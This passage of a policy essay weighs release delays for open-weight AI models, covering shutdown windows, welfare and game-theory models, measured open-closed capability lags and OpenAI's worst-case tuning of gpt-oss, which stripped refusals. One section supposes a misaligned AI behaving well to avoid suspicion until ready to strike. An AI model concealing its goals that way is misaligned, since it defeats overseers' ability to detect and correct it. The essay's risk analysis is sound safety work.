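Some people think the existing lag might be enough without any rule. Scott Alexander made this argument in August 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He puts the closed frontier about six months ahead of the best open model, says this gap has held for several years, and expects it to continue. If closed models are aligned, meaning they reliably act as their developers intend, and an open model is dangerous, the closed models would have six months to warn people, prepare for the danger and work out a strategy. Even after that, Alexander expects defenders to have the advantage over attackers.

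By the assumed figures above, six months would cover a 15-week response with 11 weeks to spare. But Alexander plans to use the time to prepare defenses, with closed models doing much of the work. His scenario requires no shutdown, because in it the open model is the dangerous one and the closed models are trustworthy.

Alexander writes that nobody currently knows how to align AI. He argues that if the large companies solve alignment, the six months are a reason not to worry much about open models. The incidents involving OpenAI's test agents and Anthropic's Mythos 5 suggest that the companies haven't done so.

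If the leading closed model is itself the danger, people can't rely on its warnings and instead need the six months to find out what is wrong and stop it. As with the plan in *Thoughts on open source AI*, stopping it would also take away the defenses built on it, so defenders would need older hosted models, or open ones, that still work. The open model that arrives six months later might have the same fault, especially if its developer trained it on the closed model's answers.

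A misaligned model might also give nobody a reason to act. Alexander argues that a superintelligent AI would try to avoid alarming people until it was ready to strike, so it would be foolish to wait for it to reveal itself, and preventing an AI takeover needs work in advance. The same argument weakens any delay that depends on observation, because six months of good behavior would prove little about a model that was behaving well to avoid suspicion. A delay works better against faults that the model has no reason or no ability to hide.

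Alexander also thinks the public hates preparing for disasters and loves reacting after them, as with 9/11 and COVID. He finds this tolerable for misuse. He expects criminals to use open models to hack companies, perhaps causing billions of dollars in damage, and governments to respond by restricting open weights long before the internet collapses. He expects the same with biological weapons, because AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and a government will panic after the first small attack. He accepts that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that none might happen between those two points, but he thinks the hacking alone would probably get people's attention.

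If governments act only after the first attack, though, most of the six months' warning will go unused. By then the weights that made the attack possible will be public, and the attackers would keep their copies despite a ban. Acting that late may be acceptable for hacking but not for a pathogen that spreads between people.

The argument also depends on companies telling outsiders what they find. The industry letter of July 2026, as Willison quotes it, warns that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The signatories meant this as a reason not to rely solely on closed models, but it is also a reason to require developers to report problems during the window. A six-month lead helps everyone else less if the developer spends four of those months investigating in private.

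### Which capabilities are worth withholding

People who worry mainly about an AI takeover disagree about whether developers should withhold every dangerous model. Some accept that publishing a model that could significantly help an amateur make a biological weapon could lead to a great many deaths, mostly by adding a small chance of a pandemic. But open weights also let researchers outside the companies retrain a model, examine its internal workings and test safety methods on it, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. If a takeover is by far the larger danger and this work makes it somewhat less likely, publication could prevent more deaths than it causes. People who hold this view don't campaign for such releases, because the benefit is uncertain, but they wouldn't put political effort into opposing them either.

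Their view changes for models that can greatly speed up AI research, or copy themselves and keep running without human help. They would expect publishing such models to do more harm than good, because precautions against a takeover would have to cover every copy, and someone would run the published weights without those precautions. The ability to shut a model down matters far more for these models than for ones whose main danger is the advice they give.

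The argument is useful for deciding where to put a capability limit, but it depends on several judgments. Publishing weights is beneficial largely because outside researchers have limited access to closed models. If companies let vetted researchers retrain and inspect those models, publication would add less. Someone who thinks a takeover is unlikely, or who trusts governments and companies to prevent one, would give more weight to deaths from biological weapons.

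A developer following this approach has to recognize the more dangerous level before publishing a model, but tests can underestimate what a model can do. The approach therefore needs a hosted period as well as a limit, so that people can discover through use what the tests missed. One argument for introducing the hosted period early is that mistakes do less harm then. Supporters of the approach reply that an early fight over models they don't much object to would use up a lot of resources and might not set a useful precedent.

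Another suggestion is to require a hosted period only if open models are about to match closed ones. Defenders would use the new model through its developer's servers before the weights were released. The rule would impose no burden while open models lag closed ones by comfortably longer than the response takes. But a government would introduce it when several developers were already close to the same capability. Unless it bound nearly all of them, a developer it didn't cover would probably publish its weights within weeks.

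### Who a delay holds back

A delay doesn't hold everyone back equally. A state agency may be able to steal a model, distill it or use a foreign one, while a small security team has to wait for the release. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a welfare model around this difference, that is, a calculation of the total benefit and harm to society under each release policy. It covers three groups:

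- sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organized criminals, who look for a substitute if they can't get the original;
- opportunistic adversaries, who become more numerous as a model becomes easier to get;
- defenders, meaning the many independent people and organizations that maintain and protect software.

A laboratory has a finished model and chooses among four policies. The welfare figures below come from Commey's baseline values and have no natural unit, so only their order and the differences between them matter. A less negative figure is better.

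| Policy | Who gets the model | Irreversibility cost | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Hosted or approved users only | 0 | −1.459 |
| Defender-first window | Selected defenders at once, everyone later | 0.38 at release, discounted for the wait | −1.067 |
| Safeguarded open weights | Everyone at once, with default safeguards | 0.38 | −1.112 |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Everyone at once, with few safeguards | 0.52 | −1.955 |

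Much of the result depends on the waiting times. While the laboratory withholds the model, each group has a constant chance at any moment of finding an adequate substitute. If the rate is λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's baseline rate for sophisticated adversaries, λ_S, is 0.95, which gives an average wait of about 1.05 years. For defenders, λ_D is 0.70, which gives about 1.43 years. The rates of independent routes to a substitute add up. If rival releases contributed 0.50, distillation 0.30 and theft 0.15, the total would be 0.95.

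By Proposition 1, adversaries under restriction have the capability for longer than defenders, on average, exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. Commey counts later years for less, at a discount rate ρ of 0.35, so a group's discounted time with the capability is λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)). At the baseline values, this is 2.09 years for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders, a difference of about two months.

Proposition 2 is a formula for how much immediate release adds by a chosen date. People who would have found a substitute by then gain little. If the capability is worth q to a group that finds substitutes at rate λ, release adds q × e^(−λt) after t years. At the baseline rates, if the capability is equally useful to both, defenders gain about 0.50q after one year and sophisticated adversaries 0.39q. Opportunistic attackers, who would rarely have found a substitute, gain nearly all of q. But in one of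 Commey's examples, defenders find substitutes much faster than adversaries, and release adds 3.7 times as much to the adversaries as to the defenders.

Proposition 3, which assumes for simplicity that harm rises in proportion to capability, gives a threshold for λ_S above which publishing the weights is better than controlled access, because sophisticated adversaries would soon have the capability anyway. The threshold is ρθ/(1 − θ), where θ is the net loss from publishing if adversaries could never find a substitute, divided by the harm they would do if they had the capability from the start. If θ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.35 a year, so publishing is better if adversaries would take less than about three years on average to find a substitute. If θ is 0.9, the threshold is 3.15 a year, and they would have to take less than about four months. If θ is 1 or more, controlled access is better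 no matter how quickly they find one.

Under Proposition 4, the threshold falls as independent defenders become more productive, provided that enough of them get the published weights. Controlled access is harder to justify where many volunteers would use the weights to fix software that no company maintains.

Commey's welfare model accounts for the loss of the ability to shut a model down through an irreversibility cost, included because nobody can recall the copies. A higher cost raises θ and therefore the threshold. Someone who thinks an unstoppable model could be catastrophic can set the cost high enough that the welfare model always favors controlled access. Commey takes the social value of catastrophic outcomes as an input and says the baseline values are illustrative. The welfare model can therefore show how much the result depends on the irreversibility cost, but not what that cost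 is.

In the baseline, the defender-first window does best, with an optimal length of 1.72 years. Commey warns against treating this result as a recommendation because the optimal length is close to the two-year maximum he allowed. He then tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Safeguarded open weights did best in 43.6 percent of them, the defender-first window in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 percent. Controlled access did best in 32.3 percent when he widened the input ranges and in 7.7 percent when he narrowed them. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose and are not the odds that a policy is right.

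Controlled access won in 2.5 percent of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2 percent of those with the most. So the case for keeping a model hosted depends heavily on how many people would misuse it only if it were easy to get, and nobody has measured that number. Commey also lists as unmeasured how long sophisticated adversaries need to find a substitute and how long defenders need to turn access into working protection.

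One reason not to treat a capability limit as a complete rule is that two equally capable models may deserve different treatment if adversaries already have a substitute for only one of them. If a hostile state already has the capability, withholding the model doesn't remove that capability. Control is then worthwhile only if the misuse and lasting losses it prevents outweigh what defenders lose by going without the model.

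### The odds that a head start works

Proposition 5 is the closest Commey comes to the timing condition. Selected defenders receive the model on day one, but the head start is useful only if they finish deploying protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If T_P is the time defenders need, T_S the time adversaries need and τ the length of the window, the condition is

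T_P < min(T_S, τ)

Let defenders finish at a rate μ per year. The probability density of their finishing at time t is μe^(−μt), and the chance that adversaries still have no substitute at that moment is e^(−λ_S t). Multiplying the two and adding up over the window, from 0 to τ, gives

P = μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

which is Commey's result. The fraction is the chance that defenders would beat adversaries in a race with no time limit. The part in parentheses is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

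If deployment takes six months on average (μ = 2), the adversary rate λ_S is 0.95 and the window is half a year, the probability is about 52 percent. The adversary rate is Commey's baseline and the deployment rate is an assumption; neither comes from data. With Commey's baseline deployment rate of 2.5, the probability would be about 60 percent. The table shows how the probability changes with the length of the window.

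| Assumed rates per year | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, λ_S = 0.95 | 35% | 52% | 64% | 68% | 68% |
| μ = 2, λ_S = 3 (faster adversaries) | 29% | 37% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| μ = 0.5, λ_S = 0.95 (slower defenders) | 10% | 18% | 26% | 33% | 34% |

A longer window helps a good deal at first, but extra months add little once adversaries are likely to have found a substitute, just as doubling the delay added nothing in the earlier example. Faster deployment keeps helping, so Commey would tie a defender-first release to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, rather than to a fixed period. A developer could apply the same idea to a shutdown by publishing only after it had practiced stopping the model and an outside evaluator had confirmed that the shutdown worked.

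Commey's formula doesn't represent a shutdown. T_P is the time people need to install protection, and the harm comes from people misusing the model, never from the model acting on its own. The formula has no step for detecting a fault or deciding to withdraw the model. An installed patch also keeps protecting a system after attackers get the capability, whereas shutting down a hosted model does nothing about weights that someone else publishes later.

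If equivalent models appeared at the adversary's rate, λ_S = 0.95, a 15-week response would finish before one appeared about 76 percent of the time, provided that the developer's own delay is at least 15 weeks. A longer delay doesn't change this figure. But the calculation assumes that a substitute is equally likely to arrive in any week, and real releases probably don't come that evenly. It also treats the private acquisition of a substitute as if it were publication, so the figure is at most a rough estimate.

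### Games between laboratories, attackers and defenders

Commey discusses two papers that apply game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others do, to different parts of the timing problem. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) study how long a laboratory should give defenders exclusive access. In *Why Open Source?*, Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) study why developers open their models.

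In Landolt and colleagues' game, a laboratory first announces how long it will keep a new model from attackers. A defender and an attacker then race over up to three software flaws in one-week rounds. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine more weeks to install. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write working code to exploit it, or work backwards from the patch once it ships. Because the defender has more steps, giving both sides a better model at the same time doesn't help the defender much. As the shared model improved from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's losses hardly changed.

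Giving the newer model to the defender alone reduced both attacks and losses. Withholding it from everyone didn't create this advantage, because both sides kept the older model. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best window was 24 rounds, about 168 days. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, and Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before the public release. This is some evidence that a head start can protect defenders.

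The 168-day figure depends on several choices. With one flaw instead of two, the best window was 12 rounds. Landolt and colleagues chose the cost of delay themselves because no public data exist, and they took the success rates from five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1. They describe the result as evidence for the strategy, not for a precise duration. Exclusive early access was still best in 80 to 95 percent of the cases they drew at random from the experts' range of estimates.

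The game has one laboratory and one generation of models, and attackers can't get the new capability from anyone else during the window. This is the main difference from Commey, who assumes attackers may find a substitute at any time. "Public release" in the game means attackers get access, through either a hosted service or published weights. The 168 days are therefore an estimate of how long defenders might need before attackers can use a model at all. A laboratory might have to wait that long before a general hosted launch, and even longer before publishing weights.

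Landolt and colleagues leave out competition between developers, which Mladenovic and colleagues model as a game. Each developer in the game tries to maximize its lead over its best rival. Opening a model brings outside contributions that help its developer, but it also helps rivals. A developer therefore opens its model when it gains more from the community than its best rival gains from the release.

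This favors openness among developers who are behind. Suppose that opening a model brings its developer 3 units of progress. If the leader can learn only 1 unit from a weaker model, the developer who opens that model closes the gap by 2. If the leader opened its model, it would also gain 3, but if its nearest rival gained 5, its lead would shrink by 2. So even if every developer started out closed, one that was far enough behind would have a reason to publish.

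The game has no release delay, no safety cost and no possibility of a shutdown. It also assumes that developers care only about their scientific progress relative to the best competitor, although companies that sell cloud services or want their model to become a standard have other reasons to publish. Still, the result matters for the rival's release date in the timing condition. Trailing developers, who include those most likely to publish weights, would find a voluntary agreement to delay hardest to keep. They are also the least likely to reach a new capability first, which helps to keep the window open as long as the leaders keep their weights closed and their lead stays large.

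A laboratory's own interests can lead it to delay release for too long or not long enough. Landolt and colleagues point out that a laboratory may choose a shorter delay than society needs because it loses money by waiting. Commey adds that a laboratory may restrict a model for longer than society would want because it earns subscription revenue from controlled access, whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer. Another company may publish too early because open weights attract customers while other people bear the harm from misuse. Commey therefore considers a laboratory's own preference a poor guide to the best policy for society.

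## How far open models trail, and how the gap is measured

The time a developer gains by delaying publication alone depends on how far other open models trail, and a trailing rule needs the same figure. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 range from about three to about nine months. Much of the spread comes from differences in the tests used and in the criteria for deciding that one model has caught up with another.

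### Matching a score to a date

The usual method turns a test score into a date. The GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes it as a subtraction:

lag = D − T

D is the open model's release date. T is the earliest date on which any closed model matched or exceeded the open model's score.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes scores and dates that can be used to measure how far open models trail. Its Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number.

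| Model | Access | Release date | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 7, 2025 | 150.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | November 18, 2025 | 153.45 |
| GLM-5.1 | Open weights | April 7, 2026 | 149.94 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open weights | April 20, 2026 | 151.60 |

Kimi K2.6 scored 151.60. GPT-5 scored lower and Gemini 3 Pro scored higher. If Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model to exceed Kimi K2.6's score, the lag is 153 days, or about five months, from November 18 to April 20.

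The shutdown window for a particular score can be longer. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025. GLM-5.1 fell just short of that score, and Kimi K2.6 passed it 256 days after GPT-5's launch, a window of more than eight months. The window for a score of 151 was five months, because closed models jumped straight from about 150 to 153. One open release can end several windows of quite different lengths, which a single lag figure does not show.

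Epoch's headline figure is a gap of four months, averaged over January 1 to May 28, 2026. It comes from a looser comparison because the scores are uncertain, with a plausible range for Kimi K2.6 of 148.44 to 159.28. Epoch recalculates the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the resamples. For each day, it measures the gap back to the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better, by this test, than the current best open model. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average gap rose to six months.

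An average over days also includes the wait between open releases. If no better open model had appeared by May 28, Kimi K2.6's lag under the strict method would have grown from 153 days to 191 with no change to the model.

By a rough estimate, the gap is closer to the strict figure. Epoch AI put the average gap in that period at 8 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11, and found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points take about seven months. The four-month figure is still useful for planning a shutdown, because it allows for the chance that an open model is better than its score suggests.

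### The estimates so far

Epoch AI's earlier study, from October 2025, found that open models had trailed by an average of three months since January 2023. Epoch put the gap at about 7 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. So by Epoch's measure, open models fell slightly further behind in early 2026.

The U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, found a larger gap. In May 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind, at roughly the level of GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

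CAISI treats AI models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θ_i and each task j a difficulty δ_j, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ_i − δ_j)

where σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 percent. If ability is higher by one unit, it is about 73 percent. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then compares each model's ability with those of earlier models. It gave equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It also chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. The trend lines compare Chinese models with American ones, which is close to comparing open with closed but not identical, since some Chinese models are hosted only.

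CAISI applied the method again to GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai published on June 16, 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. It performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and about as well at hacking as Opus 4.6, released only four months earlier.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking ability and found a similar gap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from those a data analyst might manage to those that need ten or more years of cybersecurity experience. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5,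 which was five months older.

The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model even at the time. DeepSeek's lag on this test was therefore probably longer than AISI's overall range of four to seven months. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

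AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports the nonprofit SaferAI's view of GLM-5.2 under a headline that claims more than either institute's measurements show. But the article also includes a useful point from SaferAI's Henry Papadatos about the value of a few months' lag, which is that hospitals can't adapt in a week the way ransomware gangs do.

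AISI warned that its July result did not predict whether open models would match the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. The early signs were mixed. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Chinese open models, including Z.ai's new GLM-5.3, were closing in on American ones at finding and exploiting security flaws. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, using a version of Epoch's index built from hacking benchmarks. The AISI and Epoch figures come from different tests, so they don't establish that the gap widened between June and October, but they give little support to the idea that it was vanishing.

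Later estimates disagree more. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* attributes the four-month estimate to Mozilla. By late 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* gave Mozilla's September estimate as three to six months. It suggested that the lag could reach nine months because the United States had tightened rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American laboratories had made distillation harder. On December 3, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's open model Ergo 177 days behind.

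| Source and date | What the estimate covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the strict rule |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all fields | 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
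| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo | 3 and 6 months |

### Why the choice of benchmark matters

Easy benchmarks make the gap look smaller than it is. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent and Mythos Preview 93, a difference within the margin of error. On PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a working program in another language, they scored 42 and 80. The science questions and school mathematics contests used as benchmarks are too easy for both models to show how far apart they are.

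Developers can also distort the comparison by training a model on tasks that resemble a public test, which raises its score more than its general ability. Epoch thinks makers of open models do this more aggressively. CAISI's results fit that explanation. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 79. On PortBench, which CAISI has never published, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and Opus 4.6 about 60. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both newer than Opus 4.6. PortBench may also be harder, so the two scores don't prove that Z.ai trained on the public problems.

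*How far behind are open models* reports that public benchmarks understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private ones. If the same ratio held for Epoch's index, its four-month gap would be nearly eight months. Other errors can overstate the gap. People who test open models through outside hosting companies may get a degraded version, which CAISI avoided by running the weights on its own servers. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

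CAISI tested closed models with the hosted service's filters turned off to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers get only the filtered version, so an open model that trails by four months in these tests may already be more useful to someone planning a hack than the best closed model.

GLM-5.2 trailed by six months overall but only four at hacking, so a trailing rule based on the overall figure would have overestimated the shutdown window for hacking by about two months. CAISI had no such estimate of the lag for biological weapons, and AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking results. Lags in other skills also vary. On a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models trailed by about seven months, while the top score rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months.

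### A lag in months and a lag in ability

The same lag in months can mean a small or a large gap in ability, depending on how fast closed models improved during that time. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, and DeepSeek released V4 Pro the next day. CAISI scored GPT-5.5's ability at 1,260 and V4 Pro's at 800. On that scale, 200 points correspond to about three times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times V4 Pro's. In June, yaroslavvb calculated that GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind, because it matched GPT-5.4's score of 51 on an index published by the company Artificial Analysis. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60.

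Testers sometimes report the gap only in scores. In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 before its weights were due to be released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the most serious kind of break-in, on any of the 41 flaws, while the best models achieved it on an average of 20.

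Although Kimi K3 was far behind the frontier, it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it a way in. A hosted service could have cut off such harmful use. The lag measures how long people had to prepare, but not whether the trailing model is safe to publish.

Trailing models have also become more useful in absolute terms. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that hardly anyone did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. Attackers benefit from the same progress. In tests that Epoch published in October, GLM-5.3 turned fixes for Firefox flaws into working attacks before the fixes had reached users, for about $1,000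 each. In 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year or less. A government that wanted to stop a dangerous capability by acting against data centers would therefore have perhaps a year before home computers could run it too.

### Closed models that nobody outside can score

A rule that requires open releases to trail the best closed model must specify which closed models count. Epoch includes only models with enough public benchmark results, and notes that leading laboratories don't always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. It lists a Google DeepMind mathematics system as unreleased and gives it no score. The lag behind the best existing model is therefore probably longer than the published figures, but outsiders can't calculate by how much.

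Government testers can sometimes measure models that the public can't use. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners, and it scored 57 on ExploitBench. Two publicly available models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, scored 41 and 38. GLM-5.2 scored 21, about 20 points behind GPT-5.5 and about 36 behind Mythos Preview. However, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on CAISI's other hacking benchmark.

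Counting unreleased models would make the rule looser. Suppose the best hosted model scores 60 on hacking, and a laboratory has a private model that scores 70 and another that scores 65, whose weights it wants to publish. The laboratory would have to wait if the second model were compared with hosted models, but could publish it at once if it were compared with the private one. People outside the laboratory would then first encounter that level of hacking ability in a model that nobody can shut down. Competitors also couldn't check the laboratory's claim to have a stronger model, and wouldn't know what they were allowed to publish.

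It would be safer to count only hosted models that the public can use, or private models that an independent evaluator has scored on a recorded date. Counting the private models would give laboratories some credit for time spent in private testing, if the evaluator reported its findings.

### What one developer gains by waiting

Suppose one developer reaches a dangerous capability first, hosts the model, and delays publishing the weights, while no other developer delays. The table combines the range of measured lags with the 15-week response assumed earlier.

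| Others publish an equivalent after | Window with a 6-month delay | Window with a 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 13 weeks, 2 too few | 13 weeks, 2 too few |
| 4 months | 17 weeks, 2 to spare | 17 weeks, 2 to spare |
| 6 months | 26 weeks, 11 to spare | 26 weeks, 11 to spare |
| 8 months | 26 weeks, 11 to spare | 35 weeks, 20 to spare |
| 9 months | 26 weeks, 11 to spare | 39 weeks, 24 to spare |

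A six-month delay gives a developer acting alone most of the time it could gain. A twelve-month delay gains more only if the longer estimates are right, and on any estimate at least the last three months would hold back users without extending the window. Since the lags are averages or figures for single models, a particular capability could spread sooner than the lag in its row. A developer that wanted to be fairly sure of having time for a 15-week response would have to plan for the shorter lags, which leave almost no margin.

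Most developers that publish weights are not first to a capability, and they would gain even less from a delay. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6's hacking ability, so the window for that capability had already been open for 131 days when Z.ai published the weights. If Z.ai had held them back for six months, Moonshot would probably have ended the window anyway with Kimi K3, which did better than GLM-5.2 on both of the institutes' tests and whose weights Moonshot had announced for July 27. Z.ai's delay would have lengthened the window by at most 41 days, and a twelve-month delay would have lengthened it no further. In April, Kimi K2.6 overtook GLM-5.1 on Epoch's general index after only 13 days.

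Measures that slow the other developers could add more time than this. If tighter chip rules and defenses against distillation lengthened the lag from four months to nine, as Tom's Hardware suggests, the window would grow by about five months for every capability that closed models reach first, without any developer agreeing to delay. That is a forecast, and Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro does not yet show the lag growing.

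## Tests of weights before release

A capability limit works only if someone can measure what a model can do. For a hosted model, testers can measure the service as customers will get it, including filters and monitoring. For published weights, they have to estimate what other people could get the model to do, because anyone with a copy can run it without filters and remove its trained refusals. Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, therefore argue in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that an open model reaches a danger threshold at a lower measured ability than a hosted one.

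### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI ran the best-documented test of this kind in mid-2025, before it published gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how the company tried to make a nearly finished version of the model as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The test assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a seven-figure computing budget, who could not have built such a model from scratch.

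The researchers first produced a version of the model that almost never refused. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it further on expert material, including exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the skill where it was furthest behind human experts. For hacking, they trained it on 264 contest challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. They did not publish the resulting models.

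Under OpenAI's internal policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, a model is "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged its closed model o3 to be below High, so a score below o3's suggested that gpt-oss was below High too. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

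| Test | Expert score | gpt-oss after worst-case training |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | 54% | Below experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | Below experts and o3, above the other open models |
| Laboratory know-how that is rarely written down | 80% | Below experts, about level with o3 and Kimi K2 |
| Long written questions on biological threats | About 20% | Above experts, below o3, level with the other open models |
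| Professional hacking contests | None | 3 points below o3 |
| Attacks on five simulated networks | None | 0% without hints, the same as o3 |

In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The extra training hardly helped with hacking. The model had never refused those tasks, and it mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly, misusing tools and giving up too early on promising approaches.

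In support of the release, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the model stayed below High in both fields even after this training. OpenAI also concluded that publishing the model would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close.

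SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates biological risks, found that the worst-case version of gpt-oss was about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528. While OpenAI was still testing, Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI found in follow-up tests that they were competitive with the worst-case gpt-oss. These releases reduced the marginal risk of gpt-oss within weeks, though the model itself was no safer.

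Wallace and colleagues gave the other open models no worst-case training, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added beyond those models. But they may have underestimated what gpt-oss could do, because they used only basic tools and a small training dataset with no real examples of previously unknown software flaws. A worst-case test gives only a minimum estimate of what a model can do, because a real attacker may have better data or a better method.

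Three outside reviewers (the evaluation nonprofit METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang) made 22 recommendations to OpenAI. The company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent. It declined to repeat every test with stronger supporting software because it expected little gain. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI judged itself against a shifting standard under its own framework, with no outside oversight. They add that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

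The finding that a leading open model was weaker than o3 is out of date, since AISI's tests in July 2026 found the best open models only four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* rated GLM-5.2 about level with the closed models Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 often completed an early stage of Irregular's long attack scenarios but solved none of them. Kimi K3 has since completed an entire simulated attack.

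Conclusions about biology are harder to update. In July 2025, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product, as having High capability in biology. GLM-5.2 performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model released five months after ChatGPT Agent. GLM-5.2 may therefore have passed the level that gpt-oss stayed below, but an overall score is not enough to confirm this.

### Testing without guardrails in 2026

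Guardrail-free testing means evaluating a model without the hosted service's filters and, in some studies, without the model's trained refusals. Most later testers have not gone as far as OpenAI did.

| Tester and model | Trained refusals | Extra training in dangerous skills | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
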